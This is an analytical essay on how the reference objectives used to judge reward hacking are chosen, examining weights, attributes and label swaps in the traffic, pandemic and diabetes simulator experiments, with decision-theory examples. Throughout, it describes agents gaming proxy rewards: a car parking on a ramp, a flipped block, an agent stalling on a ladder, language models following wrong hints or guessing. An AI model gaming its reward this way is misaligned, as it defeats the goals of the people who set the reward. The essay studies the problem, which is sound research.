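# Specifying the reference objective that proxy rewards are judged against

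## What a reference objective is and why a charge of reward hacking needs one

Reward hacking is a failure in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The program scores well on the reward but does badly at whatever its designers meant the reward to stand for. In a standard example, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained programs to control a car on the on-ramp of a simulated highway, with the average speed of all the traffic as the reward. Some of the programs learned to stop the car on the ramp instead of merging. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down to let it in.

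The stopped car is a success when judged by average speed, the reward used in training. It is a failure only when judged by another objective, such as average commute time, which Pan and colleagues used and which got worse. Nothing in the simulator makes commute time the right objective. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses average speed as one of two "ground-truth" objectives for the traffic simulator, and a policy that parks a car on the ramp to speed up all the others succeeds by that objective.

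Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) met the same difficulty in *Specification gaming*. They describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. They compare this with Move 37, which astonished human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. They place these two unexpected solutions on a spectrum and concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". The difference is that people wanted AlphaGo to win the game but did not want the block upside down.

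A policy is a rule that determines what an agent (the program that acts) does in each situation. After each action, a reward function returns a number, the reward. The return is the total reward over a whole run, though many papers count later rewards for somewhat less. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The proxy reward is the reward function used in training. The reference objective, which papers usually call the true, gold or ground-truth reward, is the objective by which people judge the trained policy. Reward hacking means optimising the proxy so that it rises while performance on the reference falls or stays poor. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar informal definition.

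*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sensibly restricts the charge of hacking to cases where the proxy looked reasonable to begin with. An agent that maximised the exact negative of the reference would also drive the reference down, but nobody would call that hacking, because nobody would have mistaken such a reward for a proxy.

### Scoring outcomes on several attributes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that designers often have to reward a proxy, a partial or imperfect measure of how well an agent is doing, because the agent lacks access to a perfect one. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, compliance with traffic laws and more. Many of these are hard to measure, and someone has to weigh them against each other.

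The usual way to do the weighing is the additive model:

V = Σ kᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

An attribute is a measured aspect of an outcome that someone cares about, such as travel time, and the subscript i runs over the attributes. The level of attribute i in an outcome is xᵢ, say 30 minutes. The function vᵢ converts that level into a score, normally 0 for the worst level under consideration and 1 for the best. The span between those two levels is the attribute's range. The weight kᵢ, also called a scaling constant, measures how much a move across the whole range counts. Σ means summing over the attributes, and V is the overall value of the outcome.

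Suppose a commuter has two ways to get to work and cares about time, cost and how hard the car brakes. Scores increase linearly from worst to best.

| Attribute | Range, worst to best | Weight | Highway | Back road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 60 to 20 minutes | 0.5 | 30 min, score 0.75 | 44 min, score 0.40 |
| Cost | $10 to $0 | 0.3 | $6, score 0.40 | $2, score 0.80 |
| Hardest braking | 5 to 1 m/s² | 0.2 | 4 m/s², score 0.25 | 2 m/s², score 0.75 |

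The highway scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.545. The back road scores higher, at 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.590.

The totals mean nothing by themselves. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that decision theorists normally treat a utility function as unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. A reference objective therefore needs the right proportions between its weights, but not a natural unit.

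### The decisions that go into a reference

Someone had to choose everything in that table. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out most of these choices as a procedure for non-experts. The designer lists what the task is for and asks why each item matters, until "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both traced back to "minimise time". The designer then finds something measurable for each of these aims, picks which measurements to include, and fits weights by asking a person to compare imaginary outcomes. Shi and Knox wrote this for designing training rewards, but a reference objective needs the same decisions, and the two commutes show how much each decision matters.

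The choice of attributes affects the result. If the analyst leaves out braking, the highway wins by 0.495 to 0.440. The ranges matter too. If the analyst decides that 50 minutes is the worst commute worth considering, the highway narrowly leads, 0.503 to 0.490, even though the trips and the stated weights are the same.

The most obvious disagreement is over the weights. With 0.6 on time, 0.25 on cost and 0.15 on braking, the highway wins by 0.588 to 0.553. Pan and colleagues use "misweighting" for a proxy that contains the same attributes as the reference but weights them differently. Calling this misweighting presupposes that the reference has the right weights.

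A reference objective also needs a rule for combining the scores. A cautious commuter might judge each trip by its lowest score, and the back road would then win by 0.40 to 0.25 whatever the weights. Adding the scores is a substantive assumption about what the commuter cares about, though designers often make it for other reasons. Shi and Knox assume a weighted sum partly because it is easy to interpret and partly because their method for fitting weights makes geometrical sense only for sums. Those are good engineering reasons, but they are not evidence that a passenger's preferences are additive.

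The last decision is what counts as "worse". Laidlaw and colleagues observe that a policy with mediocre results has not obviously hacked anything, so a definition of reward hacking has to set a threshold on the reference. They set it at the score of a baseline policy, the ordinary behaviour that the optimised policy would replace. In the traffic case, this is a standard model of human driving. When Pan and colleagues built a test for detecting misbehaving policies, one of the three authors instead labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its reference score with those of the other policies. The two methods can give different results, because a policy might score higher than the human driving model but lower than every other policy in the comparison.

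### Three things that papers call the true objective

In a paper, "the true objective" may mean what someone wants, what that person said they want, or a formula that a researcher wrote to represent what that person wants. These differ more often than one would expect from the shared name.

Neth takes the reference objective to be what people actually want. In the model Neth examines, the true utility function covers every feature of the world that affects how good things are, and it specifies how to trade those features against each other. Neth does not assume that anyone could write it down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes a similar view from engineering, treating the reward function a designer writes as only an observation about what the designer actually wants. The agent should interpret that function in light of the situations the designer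 had in mind. What people want in this sense is what matters, but experiments cannot plot it.

A statement is easier to obtain, but it leaves a lot open. For a pandemic simulator, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prepared the kind of description they thought a careful official could supply. On the trade-off with lockdowns, it reads, "Public health is the priority, but not at any cost." The formula behind it is far more definite, and penalizes one more percentage point of the population in critical condition exactly as much as keeping restrictions at their strictest stage. Nobody could work out that equivalence from the sentence. A language model wrote the description from a summary of the formula, which reverses the usual order. In real use, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say, a person would supply the description and "no ground-truth reward function would exist".

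Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also measured how well a formula is preserved when it is put into words and turned back into code. One language model described the code of a traffic objective in detail, and another wrote a new reward function from the description. The researchers then ranked 500 simulated runs by the old function and by the new one, and computed a correlation that is 1 when the two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 1.00 for plain average speed, but 0.17 for an objective that combined speed, following distance and acceleration. Some of that loss may be due to the second model translating the description poorly, and a human engineer might have done better. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a verbal statement and a formula as the same reference.

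Experiments mostly use a formula as the reference objective, because they need to compute a score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, gives each environment a performance function that the agent never sees. Laidlaw and colleagues use the negative of total commute time for traffic. For chatbots, they use a large reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and take a smaller reward model as the proxy. They did not train a chatbot directly on the large model because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack it too. That finding makes sense only if the "true" reward is itself an approximation of what people want.

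Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use a similar scheme. Their ideal specification is what the designer wants, their design specification is the proxy given to the system, and their revealed specification is what the system does. The scheme has no separate category for a researcher's reference formula. It is best thought of as an extra design specification that the researcher withholds from the system and uses for grading, and it can differ from the ideal specification in all the ways that a proxy can.

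### What decision analysts already knew

People were making these decisions long before anyone trained a policy, and multi-attribute utility theory studies how to make them. Its classic text is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The theory describes a person's preferences among options that differ in several respects at once, such as possible sites for an airport. An analyst works with the decision-maker to settle the attributes and their ranges, asks questions whose answers fix the weights, and checks whether the decision-maker's preferences meet the conditions under which the weighted scores can be added. Some of the mathematics comes from earlier work by Gérard Debreu (1960) and, independently, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey (1964), who worked out what pattern a person's rankings must have before an additive scale can represent them. Shi and Knox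 take the first step of their procedure from a later book by Keeney, which advises people to work out what they value before they look at the options.

Keeney and Raiffa's successors also ran experiments on how people answer the analyst's questions. They found that weights shift with the form of the question, that people adjust them too little when an attribute's range changes, and that weighted sums often misstate what people prefer. These findings bear on reference objectives, whose writers have generally had to pick attributes and weights without interviewing anyone.

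Not every charge of reward hacking is doubtful. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) includes a test that adds hints to some multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the proxy rewards the answer in the hint, while the reference rewards the correct answer. When a model follows a wrong hint, we can trust the reference score over the proxy score without a theory of weights.

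In other cases, whether a charge of reward hacking holds depends on a single number in the reference objective. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose proxy gives a reward of 1 for each room it cleans. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy never reverses the true order of any two cleaning plans. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the attic and bedroom are together worth only 2.5.

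Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Multi-Reward Hacking* for language models that earn one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Suppose that no answer can earn both, and that the model can either make a short guess, which always earns the brevity reward, or try properly and be right half the time. If the reference objective gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, trying is worth 0.45 on average and guessing 0.1, so a model that has learned to guess has hacked its reward. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, trying is worth 0.3 and guessing 0.4, so the same model has not hacked its reward.

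So when a policy's score rises on the proxy and falls on the reference, we need a way to tell whether this would happen under any reference a reasonable person might write, or whether it depends on the attributes, ranges, weights, combination rule and threshold that someone happened to choose. The result reflects the proxy in the first case and the reference in the second.

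## How reference objectives were written in the standard simulator experiments

Many experiments on reward hacking use simulators that Pan and colleagues put together in 2022. The four simulators cover highway traffic, an epidemic, a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Laidlaw and colleagues reused the first three, as did several later papers. The reference formulas in these papers are short, and you can work out which outcomes they count as equally bad with simple arithmetic.

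### Nine proxies and their references

Pan and colleagues chose tasks with several competing goals. In the traffic simulator, the policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the epidemic simulator, which uses population data from Austin, Texas, the policy sees test results each day and can raise, lower or keep the stage of restrictions. In the diabetes simulator, it sets an insulin dose every five minutes. In Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

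The researchers then wrote nine proxies and paired each with a reference objective.

| Task | Reference | What the proxy does differently | Type of error | Did the reference score fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
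| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalises illness too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smoothness too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
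| Riverraid | Game score | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Low treatment cost | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

In their terms, a proxy has an ontological error when it uses a different attribute to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time to measure congestion. It has a scope error when it measures an attribute over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

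To test each pair, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxy and scored the resulting policies on the reference. In five of the nine pairs, the reference score fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the score fell abruptly at a particular size, where the policy's behaviour also changed visibly. They call this a phase transition. The car that stops on the ramp is one example, because smaller networks merged and only the larger ones stopped.

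A "no" in the table doesn't rule out a drop in the reference score under other conditions. In the Riverraid task with too little weight on smoothness, the reference score eventually fell when the researchers trained a policy for longer instead of enlarging the network. The other Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the reference was the game's own score. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, and their scores still rose because the game gives points for passing checkpoints.

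The ontological category covers rather different cases. Speed and commute time both measure congestion, so we can reasonably ask which measures it better. In the diabetes case, health risk and treatment cost measure different things, and the second epidemic proxy leaves out political cost. In both of these cases, the proxy and the reference reflect different views of what matters, and the proxy is an error only if the reference is right.

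### The pandemic formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who needed known objectives to test a way of learning rewards from preferences, print six "ground-truth" formulas in an appendix to their 2026 paper. There are two for each of three simulators, and they credit all six to Pan and colleagues. The first pandemic formula gives each day a reward of

−10C − 10P − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02|Δs|

C is the fraction of the population in critical condition. The stage of restrictions, s, runs from 0 to 4, and Δs is the change in stage since the day before. P is a political cost that applies only on days when the government tightens restrictions by a stage. It equals (1 − ρ/0.005)², where ρ is the fraction of the population that was infected, critically ill or dead the day before. P falls from 1 when ρ is 0 to 0 when ρ reaches 0.005.

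The table shows what some one-day events cost. For tightening, it leaves out the extra 0.02 for changing stage.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Moving up or down one stage | 0.02 |
| A day at the strictest stage | 0.1 |
| 1% of the population critically ill for a day | 0.1 |
| Tightening by one stage when 0.25% are infected | 2.5 |
| Tightening by one stage when nobody is infected | 10 |
| The whole population critically ill for a day | 10 |

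In a city of a million people, an official who accepted this formula would let 9,000 people lie critically ill for a day to avoid a day of the strictest lockdown. Some people would find that callous and others about right, but an official could defend it. The political cost seems much harder to defend. Under the formula, tightening restrictions by one stage when nobody is infected is as bad as every inhabitant being critically ill for a day, or 100 days of the strictest lockdown. Staying at the strictest stage for an entire 192-day run incurs a lockdown penalty of 19.2, which is less than the political cost of tightening twice with no infections.

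The equivalence is easy to overlook. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model write a detailed description from the code. The description correctly lists one unit of political penalty as equal to an increase of 1.0 in the proportion of critical cases. The proportion can't exceed 1.0, since at that point everyone is a critical case.

The large weight may only be a way of writing "never do this". Even then, its exact size greatly affects the score of a policy that does it anyway, and the experiment was about such policies. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many public-health officials would call that a success, but it counts as reward hacking because the reference objective includes a political cost.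 Pan and colleagues justify including it by arguing that restrictions without visible infections may lead to unrest. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't support a weight of 10 rather than 1 or 0.1.

The size of the weight also affects later results. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, a policy trained on the proxy scored about −29.6 on the reference. The baseline policy, which imitated a mix of hand-written strategies and ones governments had used, scored about −12.3. If those scores are sums of daily rewards with the weights above, the gap between them is smaller than the penalty for tightening twice when nobody is infected.

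Deaths appear in the formula only in ρ, where they reduce the political penalty for tightening restrictions. When a critically ill patient dies, the penalty for that patient stops, just as it would if the patient had recovered. Because the death count never falls, once half a percent of the population has died, the government can tighten restrictions with no political penalty for the rest of the run, even if the disease has disappeared. This may do little harm in the simulator, because a policy that prevents critical illness will usually prevent deaths as well. But the formula is a poor statement of what a government wants from its pandemic policy, because it never penalizes deaths directly.

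Published versions of the formula also differ slightly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives the same weights for illness, restrictions and political cost (10, 0.1 and 10), but gives 0.01 instead of 0.02 for changes of stage. The two papers may scale that term differently, and it is small in any case.

### The glucose formulas

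One of the two glucose formulas is an estimate of what treatment costs. For each five-minute step, the reward is

−0.32u − 0.128 × [b < 70]

In this formula, u is the insulin dose in units, b is blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre, and the bracket is 1 when blood sugar is below 70 and 0 otherwise. The 0.32 is the average price in dollars of a unit of insulin, which Pan and colleagues took from a price comparison.

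Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the 0.128 as 10 × 1350 / (12 × 24 × 365). The 1350 is the average cost in dollars of an emergency-room visit for low blood sugar, also taken from Pan and colleagues, and the denominator is the number of five-minute steps in a year. The formula therefore amounts to assuming that someone whose blood sugar stayed below 70 all year would go to the emergency room ten times.

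Each step of low blood sugar then costs about 13 cents, the same as 0.4 units of insulin. An hour costs $1.54, a little less than five units. A run has 5,760 steps, or 20 days, so a patient who spent all of it below 70 would cost about $740, roughly half the price of one emergency visit. A reading of 69, which can usually be treated with a snack, costs the same as a reading of 30, which is a medical emergency.

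The formula assigns no cost to high blood sugar, although outside the simulator it also puts people with type 1 diabetes in hospital if they go without insulin. The cheapest treatment under the formula is therefore the least insulin that will keep the patient alive. Death carries a separate penalty of 10¹³, or ten trillion dollars in the formula's units. This penalty is meant to make survival a constraint rather than to put a price on death, and the weights cover everything short of death.

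The other formula is about health:

−10 × [3.5506 × (ln(b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]² − 10u

with the same penalty for death. The first term is a risk curve. It is zero at a blood sugar of about 139 and rises on both sides, more steeply for lows than for highs: a reading of 70 is as bad as a reading of 280, and each costs 25. Laidlaw and colleagues describe their health reward as a standard measure of risk, and Liu and colleagues call it "magni_bg". The curve has some features that a layperson wouldn't expect. A reading of 90, perfectly ordinary in someone without diabetes, costs as much as one of 216. That may be sensible for a patient on insulin, who can slide from 90 into dangerous territory quickly.

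The insulin term penalizes one unit of insulin as much as one five-minute glucose reading of 90 or 216. Risk curves can come from clinical research, but someone still has to decide how much extra risk to accept to avoid a unit of insulin. That depends on why insulin is penalized. If the worry is that too much will cause low blood sugar, the risk curve already accounts for that.

The two formulas differ most at high blood sugar. Holding a patient at 280 incurs a penalty of 25 per step under the health formula, before counting insulin, and no penalty under the cost formula. A policy can therefore score very well on one and terribly on the other.

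### The traffic formulas

The simpler traffic formula is the average speed of all the cars. The other combines a speed score, a penalty for following too closely and a penalty for accelerating or braking hard, with weights of 1, 0.1 and 1 respectively. The speed score is 1 when every car travels at a target speed and 0 when they all stand still. The penalty for following applies when an autonomous car is less than one second behind the car in front. A single autonomous car following half a second behind lowers the total by 0.05, the same as slowing every car by 5% of the target speed.

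The two formulas also treat a parked car differently. If one of 25 cars stops on the ramp so that the other 24 can drive at the target speed, the average speed is 96% of the target. Parking therefore gives a higher average speed than merging if merging would slow all 25 cars equally, by more than 4%.

The speed score in the combined formula is stricter because it uses the square root of the summed squared shortfalls, so one very slow car lowers the score more than the same total loss of speed spread over many cars. With 24 cars at the target speed and one parked, the score is 1 − 1/√25, or 0.8. Without the other two penalties, parking scores higher than merging only if merging would slow every car by more than 20%.

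With commute time as the reference, a car that parks and never leaves eventually lowers the score, because its own commute grows for as long as the simulation runs and comes to outweigh any time the other drivers save. Laidlaw and colleagues' proxy-trained policy scored about −57,400 on their commute-time reference, compared with about −2,300 for the baseline of ordinary human driving. The parked car counts as a slight inconvenience, a serious one or a disaster depending on which of three plausible measures of traffic flow the researcher picks.

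The combined formula, as printed, can also score a collision higher than a step without one. A step with a collision scores 0, while other steps can score below 0. Even if every car is at the target speed, the total is negative when the autonomous cars accelerate or brake by more than 1.1 on average (presumably in metres per second squared), which is fairly gentle driving. If crashes also end the run, a policy would lose any reward it could have received afterwards, which would usually be reason enough to avoid them. In the plain-language description that accompanies the formula, safety is "the absolute baseline", but the formula by itself does not guarantee that.

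### Objectives that changed labels

In their diabetes experiment, Pan and colleagues made expected cost the true reward and health risk the proxy, because a patient with little money might prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones did, but they used more insulin, and the total cost went up. This was one of the paper's five cases of misalignment.

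Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but reversed the labels, making health risk the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy. The policy they trained on cost let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range, which they counted as reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) kept the reversed labels. The confusion may have started with Pan and colleagues, whose summary table gives the objective of the glucose task as minimising health risk, while their text treats cost as the true reward.

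In both experiments, the researchers found a conflict between health and cost. The results could not show which should take priority, because the researchers had decided that before training began.

The same thing happened, less conspicuously, in the other simulators.

| Objective | Pan and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
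| Diabetes: treatment cost | Reference | Proxy | Proxy | Reference |
| Diabetes: health risk | Proxy | Reference | Reference | Reference |
| Traffic: speed | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy | Reference |
| Traffic: commute time | Reference | Reference | Reference | Not used |
| Pandemic: with political cost | Reference | Reference | Reference | Reference |
| Pandemic: without political cost | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy | Reference |

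The last column covers the 2026 paper with the six formulas. One of its ground truths, the combined traffic formula, has the same three attributes and the same weights that Liu and colleagues list for their traffic proxy. Their reference objective differs from that proxy only in using commute time instead of speed. So five of the 2026 paper's six ground truths had, in substance, already been used as proxies. The exception is the pandemic formula with political cost, in which an unpopular decision can be as bad as universal critical illness.

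### What a fixed target is good for

These formulas are a reasonable choice for testing a method that prevents reward hacking. The researcher needs a proxy, a hidden target that differs from it and a way to score policies on the target, but the target need not be anyone's considered view. Formulas also avoid the expense of asking people. *Repairing Reward Functions* describes a program that corrects a faulty reward by learning from comparisons between runs. The paper uses a formula to supply those comparisons and explains that collecting enough of them from human experts would have been far too expensive.

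This defence works well for claims about whether a method can recover a hidden objective, because recovering an odd objective still shows that the method can do it. The 2026 paper benefits most. It tests its method on two objectives in each simulator, and the two glucose objectives conflict badly, so calling both of them ground truth is a strength in that test.

The defence is weaker for methods that rely on a baseline policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prevent hacking by keeping the trained policy close to the baseline. For diabetes, the baseline imitates a controller that the simulator's designers tuned, presumably to keep blood sugar healthy, so staying close to it makes sense when health risk is the reference. Their best policy scored about −48,000 on health, compared with −73,000 for the baseline and −599,000 for a policy trained on cost without this constraint. If they had kept the 2022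 labels, the same baseline might have been a worse guide, and the method might have looked less impressive.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method's results at the strength of restraint that scored best on the reference objective. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

To reduce the dependence on a single formula, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of weights after training their policies, all consistent with a given correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and scored every policy on all of them. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, their main method had a higher average score and less variation than Laidlaw and colleagues' method over a wide range of correlations. That conclusion doesn't depend on any one set of weights being right, though it does depend on the list of attributes being right,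 or nearly so. A second version of their method takes the list of attributes as known, and its performance declined when they graded it on attributes that were missing from its training. They did not try this version on the diabetes simulator, partly because they considered it "nontrivial" to choose a combination of health measures without knowing what clinicians intend.

The defence does not cover conclusions about how often hacking happens. Pan and colleagues counted five cases of hacking among nine pairs that they constructed themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues say they tuned their training settings largely to make sure hacking would occur when no remedy was applied. That is the right way to test a remedy, but it means the results don't measure how often hacking happens.

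Showing that a policy did something people would not want requires a reference objective that is fixed and that also represents the goals of some actual people. Pan and colleagues report that more capable agents often get higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards. This is safe as a statement about pairs of reward formulas, but they also offer it as a warning about AI systems that work against human goals, and for that the true reward has to represent such goals.

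The parked car meets this requirement fairly easily, since we don't need a formula to see what is wrong when its passenger never gets to work. The early lockdowns are a much weaker case. They kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, and the objection to them rests on political damage that nobody seems to have checked against what officials or voters think. The 2022 diabetes result is weaker still as evidence of misalignment, because the patient received safer treatment at a higher price. Patients who struggle to pay for insulin might well call that a failure, though most of their doctors would not.

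## Choosing the attributes, and how the list changes the weights

The two diabetes references differ in what they count. Decision analysts try to settle what to count before they ask about weights, by drawing an objectives hierarchy, or value tree, with broad aims at the top and measurable attributes at the bottom. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, draw one for buying a flat in London. It splits into costs and benefits, and the benefits split into space, character and closeness to work.

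An analyst can build the tree from the top, by asking how someone would achieve each broad aim, or from the bottom, by asking which differences between the available options matter. Morton and Fasolo suspect that trees built from the bottom fit the options at hand but don't carry over to new decisions. That would be a problem for a reference objective, because a trained policy may do something that none of the earlier options did. For example, someone who built a traffic tree by comparing ordinary drivers would have had no reason to ask whether each car ever leaves the ramp.

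In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues collect the textbook requirements for a good hierarchy. It should cover every important consequence, stay short, avoid overlaps, and use attributes that people can understand and measure. The first two requirements conflict, and either omitting important consequences or making the hierarchy too long can change whether a behavior is judged to be reward hacking.

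### Ends and means

Ralph Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, he uses the example of a pipeline. Following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which reduces accidents and therefore deaths and environmental damage. Only deaths and environmental damage belong in the evaluation. An analyst who also scores the pipeline on safety procedures counts the same benefit twice.

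The commuter from the first section gave time a weight of 0.5 and preferred the back road by 0.590 to 0.545. Suppose the analyst double counts time by adding "avoiding congestion", which the commuter cares about only because congestion makes the trip longer. Each road gets the same score on this attribute as on time, 0.75 for the highway and 0.40 for the back road. If the new attribute gets a weight of 0.2 and the others shrink in proportion, the highway wins by 0.586 to 0.552. Time now has an effective weight of 0.6, although the commuter's preferences haven't changed.

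The commuter could prevent this by dividing the original 0.5 between time and congestion. Experiments on splitting attributes show that people are bad at making that correction, which is why Keeney's rule is useful.

The same aim can be an end in one decision and a means in another, as a summary of Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* points out. A traffic engineer might reasonably treat short commutes as an end, while a city planning new housing would treat them as a means to a better life for its residents. So a researcher has to say which decision a reference objective is for before anyone can check it for double counting.

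Sometimes only the means to an end can be measured. The combined traffic formula scores following distance, presumably because tailgating causes crashes. This can lead to a different error, giving the means too much weight. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) describes a 1987 experiment on pollution control in which participants gave too much weight to emission levels compared with the illness that emissions cause.

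### When a policy can collect the means repeatedly

Double counting shifts a weight in a single choice between two roads, but it can do far more damage when a policy can earn credit for the means repeatedly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this for a small example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

They distinguish the reward of a state, r, from its value, V*. The value is how much extra reward, above the long-run average, the best policy can expect to collect from that state onwards. A state that is unpleasant in itself can have a high value because it leads somewhere good. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling,

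r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes it to the means, for a reward of −1, and from there it can move to the end, which gives a large reward M. It then returns to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common state or at the means indefinitely.

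With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average, and one that stays at the means earns −1, the worst possible result. Suppose the agent is instead given a proxy made of 97% reward and 3% value. If we set the common state at 0, the means is worth about 1.9 on this proxy and the end is still worth about 100. Moving on earns a proxy average of only about 1.0 per step, because the agent spends so long waiting in the common state. Staying at the means earns 1.9 per step, so the agent stays there.

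Marklund and colleagues prove that, in the three-state example, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the policy that maximises the proxy gets the worst possible true reward once M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect, but don't prove, similar trouble in other environments where the agent can't reach the most rewarding states often and can easily revisit some state that has a high value but a poor reward. They also concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings.

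Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward learned from human feedback. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because the learned reward gave it credit for being about to succeed.

If a reference objective contained the same mistake, the agent on the ladder would get an excellent score. This could easily happen when the reference is learned from people's choices, like the large reward model that Laidlaw and colleagues used for chatbots. People often choose an action because of where it leads. Marklund and colleagues show that when people choose between single steps this way, a standard learning method that assumes they care only about immediate reward learns the value function and treats it as the reward.

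Designers have a good reason to include means to an end in a training reward, since frequent small rewards speed up learning. That reason doesn't apply to a reference objective, which is only used to grade the finished policy.

### Attributes left out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, report that people listing their own objectives often miss up to half of the ones they later call important. Researchers usually test this by asking people for a list and then showing them a longer one, on which they recognise objectives they had failed to name. According to Keeney, the missing objectives matter to people about as much as the ones they listed. He advises analysts to question each person separately, because members of a group anchor on one another's ideas.

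*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how such an omission affects a proxy. In its model, L attributes describe the state of the world, and a person's utility increases with each. A resource constraint limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute uses some of the resource. The agent's proxy depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The agent keeps raising the proxy until it reaches its maximum.

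Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resource to raise one the proxy includes.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest level may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. For any level of utility, however low, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Optimising the proxy then eventually pushes utility down to that level or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes, because the agent can't keep raising one attribute without lowering another,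 and past some point the loss outweighs the gain.

These are strong assumptions. Leaving out an attribute may do little harm if it doesn't compete with the others for resources or can't fall far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the agent can hold every omitted attribute constant, though they admit that this is hard when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown.

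In the example used to illustrate the model, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table follows one possible path, on which no attribute can fall below zero.

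| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement, each | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity and well-being, each | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy: revenue + engagement | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Utility: all four | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Reference without well-being | 9 | 15 | 14.1 |
| Reference without revenue or engagement | 14 | 10 | 0 |

The full utility rises at first and then drops below its starting level. The last two rows show the case where the omission is in the reference.

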